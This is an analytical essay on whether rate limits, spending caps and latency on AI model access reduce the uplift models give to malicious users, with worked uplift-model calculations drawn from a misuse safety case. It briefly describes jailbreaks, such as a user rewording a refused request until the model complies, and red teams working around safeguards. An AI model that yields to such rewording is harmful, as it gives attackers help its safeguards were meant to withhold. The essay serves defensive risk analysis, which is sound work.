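# Does slowing access to AI models limit the help they give to people who would misuse them?

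## What it means to slow down access to an AI model

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their most capable AI models on their own computers, and customers use the models over the internet. Each company limits how much a customer can request per minute, day or month. These limits help share computing capacity and control bills. Researchers in AI governance have also proposed them as a safety measure, reasoning that malicious users will do less damage if they get less out of a model per hour. Whether that is true depends on what those users lose by waiting.

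Suppose a user wants to break into a small company's computers and asks a model to write the program he needs. The developer trained the model to refuse such requests, but the user rewords his until it complies. If the service delivers the program after three days instead of three minutes, there are almost three more days in which something might spoil his plan. The company might fix the flaw he means to use, or the AI provider might notice what its model wrote and cancel the delivery. If neither happens, he carries out the same attack with the same program three days later.

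Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and providers measure and price usage by the token. A query is one request to a model and its answer. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers (separate programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content), account bans and identity checks. The user's rewording was a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse.

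Uplift is how much an AI model increases an actor's chance of causing harm, or the amount of harm they cause. If a user has a 10% chance of getting into a company's network on his own and a 25% chance with the model, his uplift is 15 percentage points. A delay works as a safeguard to the extent that it reduces this uplift, so a three-day wait that leaves his chance at 25% provides no protection.

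### Latency and throughput

An AI service can be slow in two ways. It can have high latency, which means a long time between sending a query and receiving the answer, or low throughput, which means a user can get little model output per unit of time. A service can have one of these problems without the other. For example, if a service takes a day to answer each question but can work on a thousand at once, a user who sends it a thousand questions will have all the answers a day later. If a service answers instantly but only once a day, the same user will get the first answer immediately but wait about two years and nine months for the last.

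Throughput equals the number of queries in progress divided by the latency of each. A service that takes a day to answer each query but handles a thousand at once can therefore give a customer a thousand answers a day, if the customer can keep that many queries in progress. If each question depends on the previous answer, as when someone debugs a program step by step, the customer gets only one answer a day.

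Real products resemble both. Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes a service that accepts up to 100,000 requests at once, at half the normal price. Most batches finish within an hour, and requests not processed within 24 hours expire. A full batch that took the whole day would still average 69 answers a minute. With some models, a single batched request can return 300,000 tokens, or about 225,000 words, though generating that much may take more than an hour. Google's Gemini app is closer to the instant but rationed service. In May 2026, Google let subscribers send its Pro model up to 30, 100 or 500 prompts a day, depending on their plan.

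A rate limit caps the number of queries or tokens a customer can use per minute or per day. It restricts throughput but does not affect latency until the customer reaches the limit. A total cap limits how much a user can get altogether, however long the user waits. Under a rate limit of *r* queries a day, a patient user can still complete a misuse project that needs *N* queries, but it takes at least *N*/*r* days. Under a total cap of *C* queries, the user cannot complete a project that needs more than *C* queries on that account.

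### The limits that providers set today

Businesses and programmers mostly use these models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models once they are in use, lists the API limits that four large providers publish. It lists Anthropic's limits as 50 requests a minute on the lowest paid tier and 4,000 on a high one.

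A limit of 50 queries a minute allows 72,000 a day. A user with 200 queries would get through them in four minutes. The limit would delay him by three days, as in the opening example, only if he had 216,000 queries.

Anthropic has since raised its limits. On 1 December 2026, Anthropic's *Rate limits* listed a limit of 4,000 requests a minute, or 5.76 million a day, for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's most capable public model, on the lowest of three standard tiers. No customer on that tier could make that many requests and get answers of useful length, because Anthropic also limits output to 100,000 tokens a minute. Spread over 4,000 requests, that is 25 tokens, or about 19 words, for each answer. With answers of 1,000 tokens, the limit is 100 requests a minute, or 144,000 a day.

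Each standard tier also has a monthly spend cap, which customers reach even sooner. Anthropic's product announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2*, sets the price at $40 per million output tokens. The last two columns below use that price. They leave out the cost of input, so real customers would get somewhat less output.

| Anthropic tier | Requests per minute | Output tokens per minute | Monthly spend cap | Output the cap buys | Time to use it up at full rate |
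|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 100,000 | $500 | 12.5 million tokens | about 2 hours |
| Build | 10,000 | 300,000 | $1,000 | 25 million tokens | about 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Scale | 13,000 | 800,000 | $200,000 | 5 billion tokens | about 4 days |

So the $500 monthly spending limit is the one that constrains a heavy user on the Start tier. Once he has spent it, access pauses until the first day of the next month, unless Anthropic grants him a higher limit before then. $500 buys more than nine million words, the length of roughly a hundred novels, so someone who wants one program or one set of instructions will never come near the limit. Because the allowance renews every month, it is strictly a rate limit with a long period rather than a total cap.

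Customers who hit a per-minute limit lose very little time. Anthropic's servers reject the excess request, usually with the number of seconds to wait before trying again, and the allowance refills continuously instead of resetting at fixed intervals. New customers may start on an evaluation tier with lower limits, which Anthropic describes as part of its defence against fraud and abuse. These limits rise automatically as the customer builds up a history. A separate "ramp limit" restricts how quickly any customer's usage can grow from one minute to the next.

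OpenAI's limits are similar. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Rate limits* listed 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 requests a minute for its main models, with monthly usage limits of $500, $5,000 and $200,000. OpenAI moves customers up a tier automatically based on the total credit they have bought, and $500 is enough for the top tier. Google limits use per minute and per day, and also caps spending over any ten minutes. That cap was $10 on its first paid tier in July 2026. Only Google, of the three companies, publishes a waiting period for moving up. Customers reach the second paid tier once they have paid $100 and three days have passed since their first successful payment, and the third after $1,000 and 30 days.

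The tightest limits are in the chat products, but even there they vary a lot. Free users of ChatGPT can send unlimited everyday text messages, subject to safeguards against abuse, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*. Access to the strongest models is more limited. In September 2026 OpenAI estimated that a customer on a Standard seat, the lower of two seat types, could send GPT-6 Astra between 5 and 45 messages in a five-hour window. At five messages per window, a dozen questions would take about ten hours. Even a person with only a few questions might notice this limit, but the delay is still much shorter than three days.

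OpenAI gives three reasons for its limits: to protect against abuse, to give everyone fair access and to manage the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone who floods the API with requests to overload it, which is an attack on the service and has nothing to do with what the answers contain. Google gives much the same reasons. Anthropic lists misuse first, alongside managing capacity, and adds that the limits reduce unintentional overspending. It also says it designed them to have little effect on common patterns of use, which means they will also have little effect on a malicious user whose traffic looks ordinary.

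When the companies discuss specific kinds of misuse, they are mostly concerned with volume. OpenAI advises developers who build products on its models to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each of their users, to protect against "automated and high-volume misuse", and to consider a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. These limits are sensible against a spammer, but they would not have singled out the user in the opening example, who sent a handful of requests.

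### Rate limits as a safety proposal

The idea that such limits could serve safety is older than the current models. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers should look beyond which files and findings to publish, and offer their models as tools that people can use without downloading them. Someone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its safety features, whereas a cloud service lets people do only what it permits, and the developer can later change the rules or shut a user out. His main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI then offered to approved users through an API.

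Shevlane listed rate limits or quotas on the number of times each user can query a model as one way to control how people use it, alongside vetting users and monitoring what they do. He did not work out which harms these limits would prevent. He also suggested quotas as a defence against model stealing, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers. The reason for quotas is clearer there, because the thief needs a great many answers.

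*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin, 2023) describes rate limiting as a charge or delay imposed on information that flows to or from a user, and compares it to spam prevention in email and transaction fees on blockchains. According to the paper, rate limiting defends against high volumes of content from a single source, but a badly set limit hinders honest communication or favours people with ample resources. The paper also says the method is largely confined to models that someone controls centrally. Nobody can enforce a limit on an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines.

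The most detailed early proposal was *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. It covers what a developer should do after discovering that a model already in public use is dangerous, and sorts the possible responses into five groups, from restrictions on particular users to a complete shutdown. One group, "access frequency limits", would let a developer cap the number of users, applications built on the model, calls the model makes to other software, or prompts people send in a given time.

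In an invented case that illustrates this, a company raises the number of prompts its customers may send per hour. Programs that let the model work through long tasks on its own used to stall a few minutes into each hour, and now they run without a break. Many startups benefit, but so do political operatives who use the model to destabilise a small country's government, and a network of AI agents starts hunting for trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers in critical services such as energy. Over the next several months, it tracks down the people responsible and tightens restrictions on them, then lifts the limit again.

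In the story, the limit works because the operations depend on a continuous stream of queries, so slowing the queries directly hampers the operations. The limit is temporary, and the lasting fix comes from identifying the culprits. O'Brien and colleagues recommended frequency limits for reducing the scale of some incidents, for example by limiting how fast someone can produce misinformation. But they thought filtering the model's outputs was especially suitable for dangerous biological or chemical designs, where a single output may be all a user needs.

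By 2026 rate limits were in common use. All four providers in Ansari's survey already use them for billing, preventing abuse and allocating capacity. Ansari, who also examines which adversaries each kind of control would stop, rates rate limits as deployable today. He adds that they appeal to a regulator because changing a quota changes how much a model can do for its users without any new equipment.

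## The argument that a slow answer is still useful

A malicious user with a handful of requests loses almost no time to the limits that most providers set today. A provider could choose a far stricter limit, so that he has to wait days for what he wants. There is a simple argument that even this would do little to stop him. It does not seem to have a standard statement, though researchers have defended some parts of it and disputed others. It has four premises:

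1. The harmful task needs only a limited amount of model output.
2. The output keeps its value while the user waits for it.
3. Waiting does not lengthen the project much, because other steps take longer.
4. The user is willing to wait.

If all four premises are true, slower delivery removes little uplift. The user gets the same output, it still works when it arrives, and he finishes at about the same time as he would have without the delay. The premises might hold for a carefully planned break-in but not for a spam campaign, so anyone who uses the argument has to check them for each kind of harm. The argument also leaves out anything the provider does with the extra days, such as closing the user's account.

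Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, treat a model's capability as proportional to both the quality of its output and its throughput. They design circuits that slow down a running AI chip. In simulations of Nvidia's A100, a common data-centre chip, restricting a single part of the memory system cut performance by up to 80%. They argue that a slowed chip either produces the same output much later, which "slows down threat and buys time for investigation", or runs a weaker model at the original speed.

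An 80% cut in throughput makes a job take five times as long, so an answer that took ten minutes takes fifty. Ma and Forzani are partly worried about AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. If an agent is breaking into a network while the defenders try to shut it out, a 40-minute delay could decide the outcome. The same delay makes no difference to someone who wants a program for next week, so the harm he can do does not fall in proportion to throughput. Ma and Forzani also assume that some detector or authority has triggered the slowdown, so investigators already have a suspect. A rate limit that applies to every customer does not identify one.

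Other proposals to slow AI down are meant to prevent superintelligence rather than misuse by individuals. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* recommends that governments limit how fast any AI system may compute, starting at 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, and cap the total computation behind any output. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs roughly two trillion operations per token, so the speed limit would still allow about 50 million tokens a second, which is too fast to hinder an individual criminal.

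### How much output a harmful task needs

A service that delivered one token a second, or about 45 words a minute, would be much slower than most people read, but it would still deliver 86,400 tokens a day. A user who needed 300 answers of 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) each would have all 600,000 tokens in just under seven days.

Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 100,000 output tokens a minute, so the same user could get all 300 answers there in six minutes, for $24 at Claude Fable 5.2's price. The imaginary service is more than 1,600 times slower and takes him a week. The 300 answers are only an illustration, since the number varies widely from one harm to another.

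Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that some misuse may need very little output. They considered whether the cost of computing would keep criminals from using open-weight models. Training the largest version of Llama 2 cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million by their estimate, but running it cost 0.2 to 6 cents per 750-word prompt. They accepted that running a model a great many times becomes expensive, but thought a few runs could conceivably be enough in some domains, because an attacker may need only one critical vulnerability to disrupt critical infrastructure.

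This was a possibility, not an estimate, and the example supports the premise less than it seems to. A description of one vulnerability might fit on a page, but a model may have to work through a lot of code and many failed attempts to find it. If the provider's limit counts all the text the model generates along the way, the user may wait a long time for a short answer.

Anthropic published token counts for BrowseComp, a test in which a model searches the web for facts that are hard to find. Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 1.11 million tokens per task at its best setting. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to a limited group of users in April 2026, used 226,000 and scored slightly higher. If all these tokens counted against a limit of one per second, Opus 4.6 would take almost 13 days per task and Mythos Preview less than three. A fixed rate limit therefore becomes weaker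 whenever the provider releases a more efficient model.

More recently, *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimated the computing power needed for whole disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns. Puri broke real past campaigns into the texts, images and recordings that an AI model would have to produce, and measured what each item required on a V100, an older Nvidia chip. Puri then varied the uncertain quantities, such as the length of a fake voicemail, over many simulated runs. Consumer-grade hardware would be enough for nearly all the campaigns. Ten V100s, which Puri says someone could buy on eBay for thousands of dollars, would cover the upper estimate for every campaign.

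Puri assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these jobs, but acknowledged that nobody had fully shown this. Even if they are, the result only partly supports the premise, because whether a task needs a "limited" amount of output depends on the limit. Ten chips can produce far more than one token a second, so a campaign that is cheap to run on one's own hardware could still be impossible on a very slow service.

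Puri also compared the campaigns with ordinary business and research uses, such as transcribing calls to customer centres and predicting protein structures. Each of these uses needed more computing power than any of the campaigns. Puri concluded that a threshold on computing power low enough to block the attacks would disrupt a lot of legitimate work. A provider that capped tokens to stop such campaigns would probably face the same problem.

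### What waiting costs a project

Much of what a model can tell a malicious user does not go out of date. An explanation of how a lock or a chemical reaction works is as useful next month as it is today. Other output, such as a program that attacks a flaw the software's maker is about to fix, loses value quickly.

Even when the output stays useful, a delay in getting it could hold up every later step. The size of that effect depends on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines how long the whole project takes. Suppose the user who wants to break into a small company needs a program from the model and ten days to study the company's network. He can study the network while he waits for the program, and the attack takes two days once he has finished studying and has the program. He finishes on day 12 whether the program arrives in three minutes or three days, because he needs the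 full ten days for the network either way.

Planners call the spare time in a step its slack. Here the program can arrive up to ten days after he asks for it without holding anything up. If it takes 14 days, he finishes on day 16, so a two-week delay costs him four days. In general,

added time = delay − slack, or zero if the slack is larger.

A delay in some steps delays the whole project. If he needs the program to study the network, a three-day wait makes the project take 15 days instead of 12. That may or may not matter to him. A week's wait would add 2% to a year-long project, but it would make a one-day project take eight days.

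Repeated delays can also use up the slack. If he goes back to the model ten times during those first ten days and waits three days each time, he spends 30 days waiting and pushes the attack back by 20. The other steps may also get faster. If AI tools cut the study of the network from ten days to one, the slack on the program shrinks to one day, and a three-day wait delays the attack by two days.

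### Whether the user will wait

Ordinary customers often accept a delay if they get something in return, as users of Anthropic's half-price batch processing do. The patience of malicious users is harder to know, and it surely varies with what they want to do.

A user who refuses to wait can still switch to a weaker model that answers at once. In *Claude Mythos #3*, a blog post about Anthropic's model, thezvi thought that for many purposes people would want to use Mythos only occasionally, because it was slower and more expensive and an Opus-level model was good enough. A criminal can make the same choice. He can also run an open-weight model on his own computer, and Puri expects attackers to do this more often because such models have weaker safeguards and less surveillance.

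An impatient user who abandons a slowed model for one he can run at home loses only the difference in uplift between the two. Suppose his chance of success is 10% without a model, 25% with the best model and 18% with the one he runs at home. If slow access makes him switch, his chance falls by seven percentage points, but it is still eight points higher than it would be without a model.

### When each question depends on the last answer

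The most serious objection is that useful help is usually a dialogue. People ask how to do something, try it, run into a problem and come back with another question. The calculation with 300 answers was based only on the total amount of text. When each question depends on the previous answer, the delay before each answer matters too.

One hypothetical service delivers one token a second. Another takes a day to return each answer but accepts any number of questions at once. The user again wants 300 answers of 2,000 tokens each.

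| How the questions depend on each other | One token a second | One day per answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 are independent | 7 days | 1 day |
| 30 rounds of ten independent questions | 7 days | 30 days |
| Each depends on the answer before it | 7 days | 300 days |

On the first service, each answer takes about 33 minutes, and the order of the questions makes little difference. A person who sleeps eight hours a night and asks his questions one at a time would need about ten days instead of seven. On the second service, the waiting time is the number of rounds multiplied by the latency. Low throughput delays this user by about a week in every case, but high latency can delay him by most of a year.

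There is some evidence that back-and-forth with a model matters. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, studied how much language models help novices and found that results differed most between its test conditions on longer, more complex tasks. It concluded that the risk depends a lot on how effectively people work with a model, and it called for interactive tests in place of single questions. This supports the objection only indirectly, because someone might complete a long task by following a plan from a single answer.

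The user can also reduce the number of rounds by asking in his first question what to do about each of the ten problems he is most likely to meet. The answer will be longer, but he saves up to ten days of waiting. To do this well, he has to know what is likely to go wrong, which an expert can often guess but a novice finds out by failing. High latency should therefore hinder novices more than experts.

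Ansari counts rate limits among the controls designed against ordinary users and judges them adequate against users with few resources and little skill. Of the 20 controls in his survey, he rates 13 adequate against such users, six against users of medium capability and three against the most capable. But the per-minute limits he lists do not slow down a novice who sends one question every few minutes.

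How much a delay slows the user also depends on how long his own work takes between questions. Suppose he needs 30 rounds, and after each answer he spends a week building and testing something. The work takes 210 days with instant answers and 240 days if each answer takes a day, an increase of 14%. If he is writing software and each test takes a minute, the same one-day delay stretches the work from half an hour to about a month. Needing each answer before he can ask the next question slows him badly only when the answers take long compared with the rest of the round.

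### Leaving the model alone with the task

A user can avoid most of the dialogue if the model can do the whole job by itself. In the document Anthropic published about the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview, early testers who used the model for ordinary programming work reported that for the first time they could "set and forget" tasks lasting many hours. They described the task and how to check progress, then came back later. Meanwhile, the model investigated the problem, wrote the code and tested it, and it could start copies of itself to research several things at once.

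The benefits were less clear when people worked with the model step by step. Some found it too slow and got less out of it. thezvi summarised the contrast more strongly, saying that Mythos was a big win when the staff left it alone, but not when they watched it closely, because it was slow.

These are impressions, not measurements, and Anthropic presents them as illustrations. The testers were legitimate users, they had faster models to compare it with, and none of them had to wait a day for a reply. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the critical path. A programmer who waits at the keyboard loses a minute of work for every minute of delay, but a programmer or a criminal who leaves can do something else until the result is ready.

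The same may apply to some hacking. According to thezvi, Mythos was the first model to complete every step of The Last Ones, a test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, but got stuck on a different test, Cooling Tower. The institute concluded that the model could attack weakly defended systems essentially on its own. A criminal attacking such a system might need to ask the model only once.

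Whether he then waits only once depends on where the provider applies the delay. An agent usually works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a computer carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as a new query. If the provider runs the loop and holds back only the final report for a day, he waits one day. But if the loop runs on his own computer and every query takes a day, an agent that makes 300 queries in sequence needs 300 days, as would a person making the same queries. Even a ten-minute delay per query would add up to 50 hours.

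Many agents run their tools on customers' machines. Ansari surveyed four providers and found that only OpenAI clearly offered a ready-made isolated environment for them, while the others mostly gave customers guidance on setting one up. A delay on every query would therefore slow much automated hacking, and also legitimate programmers who work the same way.

Delegation is also limited for most physical tasks. A model can test a program by running it, but for these tasks a person has to do the test and report back. The user therefore still needs to go back and forth with the model, although the tests are often so slow that waiting a day for the next answer adds little to the total time.

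### Cases in which a premise fails

Someone misusing a model needs a lot of output when the harm grows with each additional answer. A spammer who sends twice as many messages reaches twice as many people, so a strict enough rate limit reduces how many people he can reach in a month.

Output loses its value if it arrives after the user's deadline. A forged recording of a candidate is of little use the day after the election, and a hacker who exploits a known flaw has to act before the targets install the fix.

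Waiting lengthens a project a lot when the model's answers are most of the work and each depends on the last, as in debugging malicious software line by line. The extreme case is a live conversation, since a fraudster who has a model speak to his victim on the phone can't pause for even a minute between sentences.

And some people will not wait. A man who is furious with his neighbour tonight may no longer want to hurt him on Thursday.

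## How to calculate what a delay does to an attacker's chances

How much a delay matters depends on how an attacker's chance of success grows with the time he puts in, and on how much of that time the delay uses up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines these quantities in an "uplift model". The paper is by researchers at Redwood Research (an AI safety group), the research programme MATS, MIT and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system stays below a stated level, and the uplift model supplies the estimate of that risk.

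Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards as delays. A patient user may eventually get a harmful answer, but he first has to find a jailbreak, then find another when the provider blocks it or bans his account. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the work, likewise describes the test results as an indication of how much safeguards slow down bad actors. A rate limit also delays an attacker, so it fits into the same calculation.

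### The inputs to the uplift model

Clymer and colleagues consider novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. To estimate the risk from its AI assistant, a developer needs to know:

- how many people make such an attempt each year, *a*
- how much damage a successful attempt does on average, *D*
- how long people keep trying, *T*, which varies from person to person
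- the chance of success after *t* days of work, both without AI, *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*), and with an AI assistant that has no safeguards, *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*t*)
- how many queries a day a user makes when nothing holds him up, *Q*
- how much time he has lost to safeguards by the time he has *r* answers, *E*(*r*)

Experts on the particular threat estimate most of these. Tests of the AI's dangerous abilities help them with *p*<sub>pre</sub> and *Q*.

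The expected damage per year is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success. If half the attackers stop after 20 days with a 2% chance of having succeeded, and the other half stop after 100 days with an 8% chance, the average is 5%. In symbols, the risk is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *f*(*t*) is the probability density of *T*. The uplift is *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant at all. (The paper's formula for the risk without AI contains the with-AI curve, which must be a slip. The no-AI curve belongs there.)

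### How safeguards enter the calculation

To measure *E*(*r*), the developer pays a red team to try to get around the safeguards. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each team member tries to get as many answered as possible. The developer records how long this takes and grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as one from an assistant without safeguards. The developer does not ban anyone during the test, but adds the time a team member would have lost to a ban, which a separate team estimates by trying to get past the identity checks.

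The developer then shifts the with-AI curve to account for the lost time:

*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

Getting *r* answers helps a user as much with safeguards as without them, but it takes longer. Suppose a user makes 20 queries a day, so that 400 queries take him 20 days. If safeguards add ten days to that, his chance of success after 30 days equals that of someone who has used an assistant without safeguards for 20 days.

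The time lost to safeguards may be small in practice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Of those who could use AI, 89.6% gave no sign of trouble with its safeguards. A real attacker might run into more refusals than these novices, who were answering test questions. But if a user loses almost no time to safeguards, *p*<sub>post</sub> is nearly the same as *p*<sub>pre</sub>, and a rate limit could be the only thing that slows him down.

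### Adding a rate limit

Clymer and colleagues do not model rate limits, and the extension that follows is not part of their paper. Suppose an attacker has a working jailbreak and wants *Q* queries a day, but the provider allows only *K*. If *K* is at least *Q*, the limit does not affect him. If *K* is smaller, then *r* queries take *r*/*K* days instead of *r*/*Q*, and the whole AI-assisted path takes *s* times as long:

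*p*<sub>limited</sub>(*s* × *t*) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*t*), where *s* = *Q*/*K* if *K* is below *Q*, and *s* = 1 otherwise.

An attacker who wants to send 20 queries a day but can send only 10 needs 40 days to get as far as he otherwise would in 20.

The total delay from a rate limit grows with every query, but the time an attacker spends on jailbreaking may not. Someone who takes a week to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for any question, doesn't have to spend more time on jailbreaking after that.

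A delay can also increase the number of jailbreaks an attacker has to find. In the deployment that Clymer and colleagues imagine, the provider retrains its safeguards every 24 hours against the jailbreaks it has discovered. If each jailbreak lasts a day, an attacker who needs 100 answers has to find five jailbreaks at 20 queries a day, but 25 at four queries a day. This effect depends on the provider noticing the jailbreaks, and the example below leaves it out.

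### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Each attacker keeps trying for *T* days, where *T* follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60, so many give up early and a few persist for most of a year. An attacker's chance of succeeding within *t* days of trying is 1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*), where a larger *τ* means slower progress. Averaged over all attackers, the chance of success is 60/(60 + *τ*).

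Without AI, *τ* is 5,940 days, so the average chance is 60/6,000, or 1%. With AI, *τ* is 540 days and the chance is 60/600, or 10%. If a rate limit makes the AI-assisted path *s* times as long, *τ* becomes 540*s* days and the chance becomes 60/(60 + 540*s*). The assumptions behind the table are that an attacker wants 20 queries a day, there are ten attempts a year, and each success does $100 million of damage.

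| Stretch | Daily cap | Chance of success | Expected damage per year due to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no delay) | 20 or more | 10% | $90 million |
| 2 | 10 | 5.3% | $43 million |
| 5 | 4 | 2.2% | $12 million |
| 11 | about 2 | 1% | none |

In this example, a cap of ten queries a day removes about half the uplift, and a cap of two removes all of it. A lower cap would achieve nothing more, since the attacker would do better to ignore the AI. The uplift disappears when the cap stretches the attacker's work time by the same factor as the AI shortens it, here 5,940/540 = 11. If a better model made him 22 times as fast, the provider would have to cut the cap to less than one query a day to remove all the uplift.

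These caps are far below what providers allow today. The lowest figure in OpenAI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is five messages in five hours, or 24 a day for someone who uses every window.

High latency stretches the path in the same way. Suppose every answer takes a day, and each day of work requires 20 answers. If the attacker can send all 20 questions at once, the stretch is 2 and his chance is 5.3%. If each question depends on the previous answer, the stretch is 21 and the AI is of no use to him.

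If an attacker had a 5% chance of success using a model on his own computer, he would switch to it once the cap fell to about nine queries a day.

The rise from 1% to 10% resembles an estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025). Righetti estimated that about 1% of science and engineering graduates could synthesise a virus in a laboratory, and that about 11% could if future AI became good enough at coaching them. But his calculation has no input for how long people keep trying, so we cannot use it to work out the effect of a delay.

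### Waiting costs less than working

The table counts a day of waiting as a full day of the attacker's effort. That is reasonable for the safeguards Clymer and colleagues had in mind, because searching for a jailbreak is work. But an attacker waiting for a daily allowance to renew can do other things in the meantime, so the wait doesn't use up a day of effort.

Suppose a day of waiting takes only a fraction *w* of the effort of a day's work. If a cap makes the project *s* times longer, it then reduces the attacker's chance of success as much as a stretch of 1 + *w*(*s* − 1) would if waiting took as much effort as working. With a cap of about two queries a day, he waits ten days for every day's worth of queries, so the project takes 11 times as long. If *w* is a tenth, those ten days take as much effort as one day of work. The effective stretch is then only twofold, and his chance is 5.3%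 instead of 1%. At the same *w*, milder caps have little effect, leaving him a 9.2% chance at ten queries a day and 7.4% at four.

At that value of *w*, the provider would need a stretch of 101, or about one query every five days, to remove the uplift completely. If waiting has no downside for the attacker, no rate limit reduces his chance of success.

But waiting still takes time, even when it takes little effort. Under the 11-fold stretch, an attacker with 60 days' worth of effort available would do 30 days of work spread over 330 days. He might accept that, or he might have a deadline or lose interest before he finishes. The result depends more on *w* than on anything else in the example, and nobody seems to have measured *w* for malicious users.

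### The shape of the curve

Under the formula 1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*), an attacker has the same small chance of success on every day he tries, including the first. This might suit someone who keeps trying things until one works, but not a project with many steps, which can't succeed until the last step is finished.

At the other extreme is a project that takes a fixed number of days and always succeeds if the attacker persists. Suppose it takes 138 days with AI and 276 days without. With the same distribution of patience as before, 10% of attackers last 138 days and 1% last 276. The average chances of success are the same as in the first example, but a cap of ten queries a day doubles the 138 days to 276 and removes the whole uplift, whereas the first example required a cap of about two queries a day.

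A delay lowers the attacker's chances much less when the task is short compared with the attacker's patience. If *τ* with AI is only six days, the average chance of success is 91%. Doubling *τ* reduces it to 83%, and multiplying *τ* by five reduces it to 67%. Clymer and colleagues designed their model for projects that take weeks or months, and they leave open how to handle harms that someone can cause much faster.

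### How many queries an attacker can use

How much a delay slows an attacker depends on how many queries he wants as well as how many he gets. Clymer and colleagues assume that he makes a fixed number of useful requests a day and would not benefit from more. In their safety case for a fictional developer, experts judge that novices would not benefit from more than three fulfilled requests a day.

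If *Q* is three instead of 20, a cap of ten or four queries a day does not delay the attacker. Doubling his time would require a cap of three queries every two days, and removing the uplift in the first example would require a cap of three every 11 days.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Those who could use AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day during four-hour sessions.

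The figures of three and 23 may not conflict. The red team may have needed any number of exchanges to get the information for each request that Clymer and colleagues count as fulfilled, so three such requests could easily take 23 prompts. A provider's limit applies to every prompt, so 23 is the better guide to how a cap of, say, ten a day would affect a novice. But some of the 23 prompts were surely of little use, and a person with a cap would drop those first.

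To be cautious, Clymer and colleagues recommend using an upper bound for the number of useful requests. This makes sense for estimating how many answers someone can extract before the provider fixes a jailbreak, but it can make a rate limit look more effective than it is. A provider that assumes attackers need 20 queries a day, when they need only three, will think a cap of four removes most of the uplift, when it removes none.

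They also point out that the number of useful queries per day may change during a project. Someone who wants 60 queries on the first day of each week and none on the other days averages fewer than nine a day, but a cap of ten a day still makes him spread those 60 over six days.

### How attackers might adapt

The uplift model also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order whatever obstacles they meet. A sensible attacker with a small allowance of requests would ask his most important questions first and find the other answers elsewhere.

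Suppose the attacker needs the AI for only four of his 20 daily questions and can answer each of the others with a ten-minute web search. A cap of four questions a day then adds two hours and 40 minutes to an eight-hour day. The stretch falls from 5 to 1.33, and his chance in the first example rises from 2.2% to 7.7%. If the limit counts queries rather than tokens, he can also put five questions into each query and lose almost nothing.

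Working on several parts of the project at once, as Hong and colleagues' participants did, also helps him. In the calculation it lowers *w*.

On the other hand, a delay may make people give up sooner. If a cap of ten queries a day also annoys attackers enough that they persist for 30 days on average instead of 60, their chance falls to 2.7%, the same as if the cap had made the project take four times as long. There is little evidence about how delays affect persistence. Of Hong and colleagues' 153 participants, 25 dropped out or missed too many sessions, even though participants were paid by the hour and those with AI got their answers immediately. People who mean to cause harm may be more or less determined than these participants.

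A delay might also deter people from trying. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year, but AI that makes success more likely could lead to more attempts. Righetti instead estimates that the share of science and engineering graduates who would try to make a virus in a given year doubles, from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million, if AI becomes a good enough coach. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the number of attacks might "skyrocket" once an attack became very profitable.

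If AI doubled the attempts in the first example from ten to 20 a year, the expected damage with AI would be $200 million instead of $100 million. A delay that deterred all the additional attempts would prevent half of the $200 million in damage, even if it didn't change the other attempts' chances of success.

### Estimating the curves from trials

Clymer and colleagues left the curves to expert judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a systematic way to collect such judgements. Researchers first estimate the risk from attackers who use little or no AI. They then ask experts how the attackers' chances and the other factors would change with given results on AI benchmarks. Finally, they combine the answers by simulation.

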